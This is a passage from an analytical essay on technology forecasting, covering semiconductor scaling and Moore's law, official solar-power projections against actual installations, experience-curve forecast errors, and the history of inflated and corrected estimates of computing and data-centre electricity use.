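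The insulating layer was also nearing the limit of how thin it could be. A 2004 press report, preserved by The Kurzweil Library as *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, describes transistors that were no more than five or six atomic layers thick in the most crucial places and leaked current and heat even when switched off. "Classical scaling is dead," IBM's Bernard Meyerson said in the report.

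Engineers had anticipated the leakage. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (2003) describes Intel's plan for "sleep transistors", which would cut off power to idle parts of a chip. Intel expected them to reduce leakage by a factor of 10 to 100 but total power by only 10 to 20%. That saving would not offset the extra power from even one shrink without lower voltage.

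On 7 May 2004, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel had dropped Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar server chip. Intel said it was shifting resources to speed up work on dual-core chips, which have two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption in Intel's newest manufacturing process and said the change would bring dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties played no part and that dual-core chips made more business sense. Both accounts can be true, since a chip that reportedly drew about 100 watts would have been hard to sell against a cooler dual-core one.

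Intel told CRN, in *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, that it would add multi-core chips to all its product lines in 2005 and that they would make up over half of its desktop and notebook processors in 2006. Its later Core 2 Duo chips ran at up to 3.0 GHz and 65 watts, according to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*, while a single-core Pentium 4 at 2.8 GHz had been rated at 84 watts.

ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), issued more than a year after Intel cancelled Tejas, still repeated the 2003 edition's clock speed forecasts exactly for every year the two tables share, and extended them to 73 GHz in 2020. Its figure for 2005 was 5.2 GHz, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz. As a footnote explains, the clock speed was calculated from the switching delay of a single transistor, without accounting for heat. That delay was still improving by about 17% a year.

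*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007) cut its forecast for clock speed growth from 17% to 8% a year, citing a limit of 200 watts for a chip that customers could afford to cool. It kept the 17% rate for the speed of individual transistors. Its clock speed forecast for 2010 fell from 15.1 to 5.9 GHz, which was still too high.

### Why transistor counts kept rising

Gelsinger's other forecast for 2010, a billion transistors, came true. Intel's six-core desktop processor of that year had about 1.17 billion.

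The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding more transistors would eventually melt the chip. This explains the decades before 2005 well. Since then, transistor counts have kept rising without Dennard scaling because designers stopped making every transistor switch faster each year. They used the extra transistors for memory, more cores, and special-purpose circuits that are idle most of the time.

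Adding cores was attractive because enlarging a single processor had become inefficient. Gelsinger cites a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack that a new design with twice the area delivers about 1.4 times the performance. Two cores in the same area can nearly double the work done if the software can divide it between them, but much software can't. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) attributes the slower growth in cores, which double only every four years in its model, to this limit and the "power wall". The number of logic transistors in the model still doubles with each generation of manufacturing.

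Coordination also helped. A chip factory needs tools and materials from many suppliers, who must each start work years before anybody can use the result. With a shared date for the next shrink, they all know when to be ready, and a company that plans for a later date expects its rivals to get there first. In the foreword to ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), the organisers hoped that a common reference would help the industry share the burden of research more evenly. Gelsinger told his 2002 audience that Moore's law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

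This is partly true, but the roadmap is also the best evidence against overstating it. The same companies set clock speed targets in the same document, with the same coordination and an even stronger commercial interest in meeting them, yet clock speeds stopped rising. A shared target can get everyone to work on a problem at the same time, but it could not stop transistors with a low threshold voltage from leaking current.

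In 2005, the roadmap's compilers greatly overestimated future processor speeds but underestimated transistor growth. In the 2003 and 2005 editions, they assumed that the number of transistors on a processor would double only every three years. Over the following decade, density came much closer to doubling every two years.

The industry kept the transistor trend going by spending more on factories and research. In 2001 Gelsinger put the cost of a modern factory at well over $2 billion. The ITRS figures are $50 million in the 1980s and over $3 billion in 2005, a 60-fold rise. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The transistor count is a straight line on a log chart, which doesn't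 show that each doubling cost more than the last. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth in the transistor count would have slowed long ago.

The industry also changed its methods while keeping the same target. Until 1999 manufacturers offered four times as many functions per chip every three years, for 1.4 times the price. Customers began to resist the higher prices, so the industry switched to twice as many every two years at a constant price. Both formulas cut the cost of each function by about 29% a year. When simple shrinking stopped working, engineers stretched the silicon crystal to let current flow faster, replaced the leaking insulator with a different material, and later raised the transistor's channel above the surface so that the gate could control it from several sides. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by the chip-technology company Rambus, conceded that Dennard's simple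 rules were no longer a sufficient strategy but remained optimistic because the industry was inventive.

### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what one counts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. By the company's own figures, this process fits about 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area of a typical chip as the previous one, which fitted about 1.3 times as many as the 5-nanometre process of 2020. The combined gain is about 1.5-fold in five and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have given 6.7-fold. The density of logic circuits alone roughly doubled, but memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

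Transistor counts have grown faster than transistor density because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia's main data-centre chip, which companies use to train AI models, had 54 billion transistors in 2020. Its 2024 successor has 208 billion, a doubling about every two years, but it consists of two dies with 104 billion each. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The count per die about doubled in four years, and the second die supplied the rest of the increase.

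Moore's law was valuable because it made transistors cheaper, and that part of the trend has held up worst. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press and analyst estimates put a 5-nanometre wafer at around $17,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000. The newer wafer holds 1.5 times as many transistors, so each one costs about 18% more. At the roadmap's old target of 29% a year, the cost per transistor would have fallen by about 85% over the same period. These prices are rough and large customers negotiate, but no plausible discount would restore the old rate of decline. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, argued in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from about 2011.

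Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 while defending the prices of his new graphics cards, so he had a commercial reason to say it. Gelsinger, who by then ran Intel and needed orders for its factories, denied it, but in late 2023 he put the doubling time at closer to three years. That rate matches the roadmap's forecast, which was about twenty years too early.

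## Solar power: official forecasts that fell short of the trend

Nearly all official projections for solar power have been too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. For years, the report's main scenario showed the solar capacity built each year staying roughly constant, while the actual amount rose several-fold.

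The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted these projections against actual installations for several years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then drew the same flat line from there.

The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* reports that the world added less than 20 GW of solar capacity in 2010, 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017. The world added 553 GW in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*, and 605 GW in 2025, according to the IEA count reported by pv magazine USA (2026). These figures are for output in full sunlight, so a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a one-gigawatt reactor.

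The 2012 edition of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* expected solar panels to generate 550 terawatt-hours in 2030, but output had passed that level by 2018, according to the World Resources Institute. The 2015 edition forecast that yearly additions of all renewable sources would level off at 144 gigawatts, according to pv magazine (2015). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes a baseline in which the solar capacity added each year declines steadily until 2035.

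| Edition | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 550 TWh of solar electricity in 2030 | 2,778 TWh in 2025 |
| 2015 | 144 GW of new renewable capacity a year, until 2040 | 800 GW in 2025 |
| 2018 | New solar capacity declines to about 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, current policies | 540 GW of new solar capacity a year on average, to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, stated policies | About 650 GW of new solar capacity a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

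The 800 GW figure comes from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The two 2025 projections come from pv magazine and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

Extending the trend in 2018 would have given a much better forecast than the agency's. If installations rose from 20 GW in 2010 to 97 GW in 2017, they grew 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate gives about 590 GW for 2025, close to the actual figure of about 600 GW. This accuracy was partly luck, because the result depends on which years are used to measure growth. Installations grew 34% a year between 2014 and 2017, and extending that rate gives about 1,030 GW. That is 1.7 times the actual figure, but still a smaller error than a flat forecast of 100 GW, which is a sixth of it.

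### "Not a forecast"

The IEA's answer, on the frequently asked questions page *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), is that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Each scenario depends on assumptions about policy. In the 2025 edition, for example, the Current Policies Scenario takes into account policies and regulations already in place, according to pv magazine.

A reasonable defence of the scenarios is that they estimate how much solar power countries will build if governments do no more than they have already announced. Governments kept doing more, so a scenario could be sound under that assumption and still underestimate how much solar power countries would build.

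But fixed policy doesn't explain the whole error. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led organisation, pointed out in 2015 that solar power had already reached the investment costs that the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040. Forecasters who were free to guess at future policy also underestimated growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the industry passed that level within about two years, according to PV Tech. The research firm BloombergNEF has acknowledged that its forecasts were almost always close to or well below the outcome. Even Greenpeace's projections were too low, according to a guest article in Carbon Brief, so bias against solar power can't be the only cause.

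The agency also publishes market reports that it does call forecasts. In May 2021, only six months after its previous forecast, it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% (Evans 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*).

Organisations use the agency's scenarios as planning benchmarks, whatever the agency calls them. Teske, an energy researcher who reviewed two decades of the Outlook, describes it as a frequent input to policy and industry decisions. Many of the models that inform climate policy have also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs fell 15% a year. Over ten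 years, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

Way and colleagues blame the low forecasts on limits that the modellers had added. Many models calculate the cheapest energy mix as if future costs were known exactly, so without some restriction they would show solar panels being built impossibly fast. The modellers therefore capped the rate of construction and set minimum costs. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for these minimums, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

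### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

C = C0 · (x/x0)^(−w)

Here C0 is the cost when cumulative production is x0, and C is the cost when cumulative production has grown to x. The exponent w measures how quickly cost falls as cumulative production grows. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the fraction saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w).

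Farmer and Lafond (2015) found in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the price of solar modules, the finished panels without installation, had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that solar production doubled roughly every three years.

1. If production doubles every three years, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.693/3 = 0.231 a year, and cumulative production grows at the same rate.
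2. Cost falls at a continuous rate of 0.10 a year, so w = 0.10/0.231 = 0.43.
3. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.43) = 0.74, a learning rate of 26%.
4. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. After one doubling it should cost $0.61, after two $0.45 and after three $0.33.

The same data also fit a simpler rule, a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two rules give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant exponential rate. If solar production doubled every six years instead of every three, Wright's law would predict a cost decline of about 5% a year, while the generalised Moore's law would still predict 10%.

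The curve does not prove that making more panels makes them cheaper. Cheaper panels also sell better, and research lowers costs even when no factory expands. Way and colleagues use cumulative production as a stand-in for effort and research, which are harder to measure.

Solar costs have not followed either rule smoothly. For several years before 2008, module prices stopped falling and then rose because solar manufacturers needed more purified silicon than its producers could supply. A trend calculated from only those years would have shown no decline. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, attributed the increase to "increased material costs and other effects" and reported that industry experts expected it to be brief. The experts were right, and prices fell 15% a year over the next decade.

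Production kept growing during the shortage, so Wright's law missed the price rise as badly as the generalised Moore's law did. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that, across many technologies, when one rule's forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

### Testing extrapolation on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested six cost formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They chose a date in the past, fitted each formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. They repeated this for every possible date.

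Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each year further ahead. For home solar electricity, the method forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

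Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is then

K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The term τ comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With five years of data, the second term is already as large as the first in a five-year forecast. In a 20-year forecast, it is four times as large.

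Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. They added a correction for this.

The table applies their corrected formula to a technology as volatile as solar modules, for which K is 0.15. An entry of 2 means a typical forecast is twice or half the true cost. The approximation is rough for the shortest record.

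| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 15 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Applied to 33 years of solar data, Farmer and Lafond's method gives a median module price of about $0.30 per watt in 2023, with a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.25. It gives about an 8% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2023 than in 2013. By this forecast, a fall in price was fairly certain, but its size was very uncertain. With only five years of data, the typical error would be a factor of 4.5, larger than the 2.7-fold fall that the trend predicts.

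Faster trends are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves five times as fast as solar modules would have a K of about 0.4, and a ten-year forecast from 15 years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about 10. That error is still small compared with the roughly 150-fold improvement the trend would predict.

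The model assumes that the trend stays constant, and the tests give this some support. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record they used from 4 years to 16, which would not happen if old data were misleading. More than 11 years ahead, however, the errors no longer balanced out, and progress tended to be slower than forecast. Few technologies had records long enough for tests that far ahead.

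Way and colleagues use the version of this method based on Wright's law, which earlier research had tested with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. The forecast errors again matched the predicted errors up to 20 years ahead. In their own test on solar power, most of the later costs fell within the 95% range. But those forecasts used the solar capacity that countries went on to build, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

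### Which technologies are missing

All these tests use the data researchers could find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. A product that failed after three years would not have such a record, and statisticians are less likely to keep one for a product that nobody expects to improve.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 13% a year in their data. They decided which to drop using each technology's complete record, which no forecaster would have had. The utilities that ordered reactors in the early 1970s, and later cancelled many of them, could not have excluded nuclear power on those grounds.

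The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil embargo, which raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material.

As a check, Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the result, but it can't reveal a bias that affects the whole collection. Their data include some trends that broke, but they argue that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

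Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The tests therefore apply to technologies that already have a record of falling costs, and are much weaker evidence about whether a new technology's costs will fall.

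### Falling costs and the amount installed

Cost alone does not determine how much solar power people will install. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the quantity of solar energy, which had grown 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy. At that rate it would supply about 11% by 2025 and 20% by 2027. They gave no error estimates for this projection and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

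RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* puts solar output in 2025 at 2,778 TWh, around 9% of global electricity demand. Farmer and Lafond put electricity at about 40% of the world's energy use, so solar power supplied roughly 3.6% of all energy, a third of what the extrapolation implied. Solar output had grown by at most 26% a year since 2018. The agency's most favourable scenario at the time, by contrast, was too low. It projected that solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, and they already generated more than half that share by 2025.

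Growth in yearly installations has slowed further. According to the trade body SolarPower Europe, whose count is higher than the agency's, installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, when they reached 664 GW. It expects them to fall 8% to 612 GW in 2026, then grow again to 864 GW by 2030. China built 57% of the 2025 total, so its policies strongly affect the world figure. SolarPower Europe expects Chinese installations to drop 24% in 2026. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* reports that installations fell 14% in the United States and 23% in Brazil in 2025.

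SolarPower Europe calls the decline expected in 2026 the first in more than 20 years, but the analytics firm GlobalData also counts one in 2018, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). If GlobalData is right, the last decline came just before installations grew about sixfold. GlobalData attributes the 2026 decline mostly to China's move to market-based prices for solar electricity and sees no weakening in the underlying growth.

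Limited grid capacity is a more lasting obstacle. Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity* (2026) quotes Francesco La Camera, head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, as saying that grids can't carry all the electricity that new plants generate. In the first half of 2026, China turned away enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year. Cheaper panels do little to fix this because they add power around midday, when there is already too much.

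The IEA is again forecasting flat annual solar additions. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for new renewable capacity from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, mostly because it lowered its solar forecasts for China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the agency now expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 GW a year and almost exactly the 2025 level. The agency can cite falling installations and crowded grids this time, but its record gives little reason to trust another flat forecast.

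Yearly installations peak at the midpoint of a logistic curve. If 2025 was the peak, the ceiling would be about 6,000 GW, twice what the world had installed by early 2026. Both SolarPower Europe and the IEA expect the total to pass that level by about 2031. Sandberg and colleagues identified inferring the ceiling from an apparent peak as a typical mistake of early estimates.

A long plateau would also slow the fall in costs. If the world kept installing 600 GW a year, cumulative capacity would take about five years to double from 3,000 GW and another ten to double again. If module prices fell 26% with each doubling, they would fall by about 6% a year during the first and 3% a year during the second.

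## Electricity for computing: the forecasts of 1999 and of today

Unlike official solar power forecasts, which were repeatedly too low, the best-known forecast of how much electricity computers would need was far too high. Forbes columnist Peter Huber and consultant Mark Mills made it in "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", which Forbes published on 31 May 1999. They estimated that the internet used about 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of American electricity. Their estimate rose to 13% when they included computers and chips outside the network and the power used to make them. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

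*The Computer and the Dynamo*, a column in American Scientist, later looked for the origin of the 8% figure and found that every source led back to Huber and Mills. Mills had set out the calculation in *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a report for the Greening Earth Society. According to Bryce, who covered the dispute for the magazine Interactive Week in late 2000, most of the society's money came from companies that mined, transported or burned coal.

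The Forbes article, which Mills and Lovins (1999) reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, also gave a rule of thumb that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. That ratio could not stay fixed for long. Traffic was really doubling every year, and if the internet's electricity use had risen in step, its share of the country's electricity would have gone from 8% in 1998 to 64% in 2001 and 128% in 2002. Mills told Congress in February 2000 that traffic was doubling "every several months", a looser version of the 100-day claim. If traffic had doubled every 100 days and electricity use had kept pace, the internet would have needed all the country's electricity in about a year.

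Mills accepted that equipment would become more efficient but wrote that the growth of computing would outweigh the gains. His forecast therefore depended on the difference between two fast rates, the growth of computing and the fall in electricity used per unit of computing, and he had not estimated the second.

### The correction

Mills had estimated the number of devices in each of eight categories and multiplied it by their power and hours of use. In December 1999, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, published their check of his inputs as *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They reduced his total from 295 to 36 TWh.

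| Category | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 250 kW per machine, cut to 19 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted each website as a server |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | 500 kW per exchange, when most used 30 to 50 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 watts per PC, cut to 200 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 1,000 watts per PC, cut to 200 |
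| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 1,000 watts each, cut to 300 |
| Routers in private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 1,000 watts each, cut to 50 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | About 1,500 kWh per computer, cut to 300 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The mainframe figure shows how the errors arose. Mills assumed each mainframe drew 125 kW and needed another 125 kW for cooling. The laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kW. The IBM mainframe Mills cited as typical had a rated maximum of 6.4 kW, and most electronic equipment uses between a third and a half of its rating. Koomey and colleagues took half of that maximum, 3.2 kW, multiplied it by four to allow for attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling, which gives 19.2 kW.

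All eight of Mills's estimates were too high. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. They were not independent, though, because Mills often used figures close to maximum power, which would inflate several categories at once.

Some of the corrected inputs were guesses too, such as five websites per server and seven hours of home internet use a week, and the memo called its results preliminary. The total of 36 TWh is about 1% of American electricity, but Jonathan Koomey, the memo's lead author, refused to let Mills quote him as saying that the internet used 1%. He thought the question had no good answer, because nobody could say how much of a home computer's electricity to attribute to the internet.

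Counting all office, telephone and network equipment, whatever its use, gave a firmer figure. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) put this equipment's share of American electricity at about 3%, including manufacturing, compared with Mills's 13%. The consultants Arthur D. Little later reached conclusions similar to Koomey's.

Mills defended his figures before Congress, saying that he had in effect assumed 750 kWh a year for each PC and that the laboratory's own 1995 study gave 650 kWh for a PC and printer. Koomey answered that the 650 kWh covered all use of the PC and included a whole laser printer, which 10 to 20 people would normally share. Using Mills's assumption that a third of office use was for the internet, Koomey got about 140 kWh.

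Anyone could also have checked the claim against national electricity sales. Jay Hakes, who ran the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, told the same hearing that sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year since. Growth in sales had slowed as the internet spread.

### Who repeated the claim

The figures spread mostly after the correction. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) found five investment banks that repeated them between May and September 2000 with little or no sign that anyone disputed them: Deutsche Bank, Banc of America Securities, Stephens, J.P. Morgan and Salomon Smith Barney. The magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, gave the 13% figure and mentioned forecasts of 50% by 2020. According to Bryce, gas companies used the 8% figure in their energy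 projections, and George W. Bush quoted it in a campaign speech in Michigan in September 2000.

By 2001, two publications were attributing versions of the figure to the EIA, although Hakes had told Congress that Mills's estimate was much too high. This gave readers reason to think that the government had measured the figure, just as the Commerce Department's sentence had done for internet traffic.

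Koomey and colleagues calculated what the 50% forecast required, which none of the banks seems to have done. If total demand had followed the official projection, computing's electricity use would have had to grow almost 15% a year from 1999 to 2010, while all other uses fell by about a third. Yet the same projection included 12% more households and 32% more industrial output. Even if total demand had grown 3.5% a year, in line with what Mills expected, other uses would have had to fall by more than 15%.

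IEEE Spectrum's *Fueling the Internet* reports that Huber and Mills later gave a longer-term forecast, in which the internet would use 30% to 50% of electricity in 20 years while total demand rose by 33%. On those figures, everything else in the country would use between 1% more and 28% less electricity than in 2000, after two decades of economic growth.

By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to conference slides on past forecasting failures by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. Mills was still pursuing the theme in August 2013, when he published *The Cloud Begins with Coal* (Mills, 2013), a report for two coal industry groups.

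### The power plants of 1999 to 2006

American companies did build too many power plants around this time. Engineering News-Record's *Power Reaches High Plateau* counts 83 GW of new capacity from 1999 to 2001, and Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* gives 77 GW for 2002 alone. Martin's *A new dawn?* (2005) reports that by 2003 the reserve margin was above 60% in the area served by Entergy, a utility in the South.

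Amory Lovins, whose low forecast of energy use in 2000 had proved right, blames the coal industry's claims about computers for the construction of hundreds of unneeded power plants. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that top officials believed the claims. But Lovins had argued with Mills in 1999 and is hardly a neutral judge of their effects.

*Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets* (Hill, 2016) offers a better-tested explanation. From the mid-1990s, 22 states opened their electricity markets to competition. Hill found that, after allowing for sales growth and fuel prices, these states each added about 600 MW more capacity a year than other states between 2000 and 2006. Independent companies, known as merchant generators, could now build plants without knowing what their rivals planned, and credit was cheap. The country added more than 250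 GW of gas-fired capacity between 1999 and 2006, costing over $240 billion.

The belief about computers was national, so it does not explain why construction was concentrated in states with new market rules. It could still have contributed, since Hill thinks companies were reacting to false signals and copying one another, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Koomey knew of one large generator manufacturer that considered changing its strategy in autumn 2000 but became more cautious after a short explanation of the measured data. Price spikes and shortages in the summer of 2000, including California's, gave investors a more obvious reason to build.

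Some people foresaw the glut. In September 2000, Seiple and Leitner (2000) warned in *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment* that some regions could have too much capacity within a year. By late 2001 developers had proposed another 300 to 400 GW, and Engineering News-Record wrote that almost nobody expected them to build it all. Power Magazine's yearly figures for new capacity from 2002 to 2006 add up to 193 GW, about half to two-thirds of what developers had proposed, though the 2006 figure was for planned capacity.

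### The flat decade

Computing then grew for years with hardly any increase in electricity use. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, about 1% of the world's electricity. Koomey (2020), a co-author, reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that over the same period the data centres' storage capacity rose 26-fold, their network traffic 11-fold, and their number of compute instances (the units in which cloud companies supply computing) 6.5-fold.

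Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity each unit needs. Compute instances grew 26% a year while electricity per instance fell 20% a year, so total use barely changed. If electricity per instance had fallen only 10% a year, data centres would have used about 540 TWh in 2018.

Three changes explain most of the fall:

- Chips and storage drives improved. The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four, and drives needed almost a tenth as much energy for each terabyte stored.
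- Operators made fuller use of their servers through virtualisation, which is software that lets one physical machine do the work of several separate ones. The number of servers per task fell by a factor of five. In 2010 many companies ran a separate machine, mostly idle, for each program.
- Computing moved to large, efficient sites. According to Data Center Knowledge, small traditional data centres held 79% of compute instances in 2010, and cloud data centres held 89% in 2018.

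Large sites waste less electricity on cooling and power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this waste as a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. The equipment figures below are from Data Center Knowledge.

| | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 92 TWh | 130 TWh |
| Cooling and other overheads | 102 TWh | 75 TWh |
| Total | 194 TWh | 205 TWh |
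| PUE | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The electricity used by the equipment rose by 41%, but falling overheads offset most of that increase. PUE cannot go below 1, and a company can move out of an inefficient server room only once. Anyone who extended the flat line was assuming that operators would keep finding savings of this size.

Masanet and colleagues were more cautious, saying that known efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing if governments and companies pursued them. At the earlier pace, that doubling would take about three years, so their claim extended only to about 2021.

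The flat line is also uncertain. *How much energy do data centers use?* cites estimates for 2020 ranging from 196 TWh, by Masanet and colleagues, to 400 TWh, by the other research group it describes as credible.

### Growth since 2017

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had corrected Mills in 1999, published new estimates in December 2024. They show American data centres using about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory dates the upturn to 2017, when the number of servers began to rise again and companies were installing large numbers of the power-hungry chips used for AI. If so, growth had resumed in the United States three years before Masanet and colleagues reported a flat global trend.

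The laboratory expected between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of American electricity. These figures imply growth of 13% to 27% a year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* report of April 2025 put the world total at about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030, which implies growth of roughly 15% a year.

This upturn is much better supported than the claim of 1999, but people still disagree about how much of it is due to AI. Lovins puts AI's share of data centres' electricity use at about a quarter in one place and at 11% worldwide in 2025 in another. He expects data centres to supply about a quarter of the growth in American electricity demand this decade, and notes that the International Energy Agency projected 62% for 2023 to 2030. Data centres' share of American electricity rose only from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024.

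Forecasters of AI's electricity use face the same problem Mills did, with even faster rates of change. Lovins writes that AI's technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year. If that continues and AI use grows fivefold each year, electricity use will grow 25% a year and triple in five years. If AI use triples each year instead, electricity use will fall by three-quarters in five years. Nobody can forecast growth in AI use precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and that growth depends heavily on whether companies keep increasing their spending on AI.

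### Requests to connect to the grid

Utilities have to plan for new demand before they know whether the forecasts are right. Utility Dive reports a backlog of up to seven years for new gas turbines, so a company that orders one in 2026 may not run it until 2033. Planners therefore rely heavily on developers' requests to connect to the grid.

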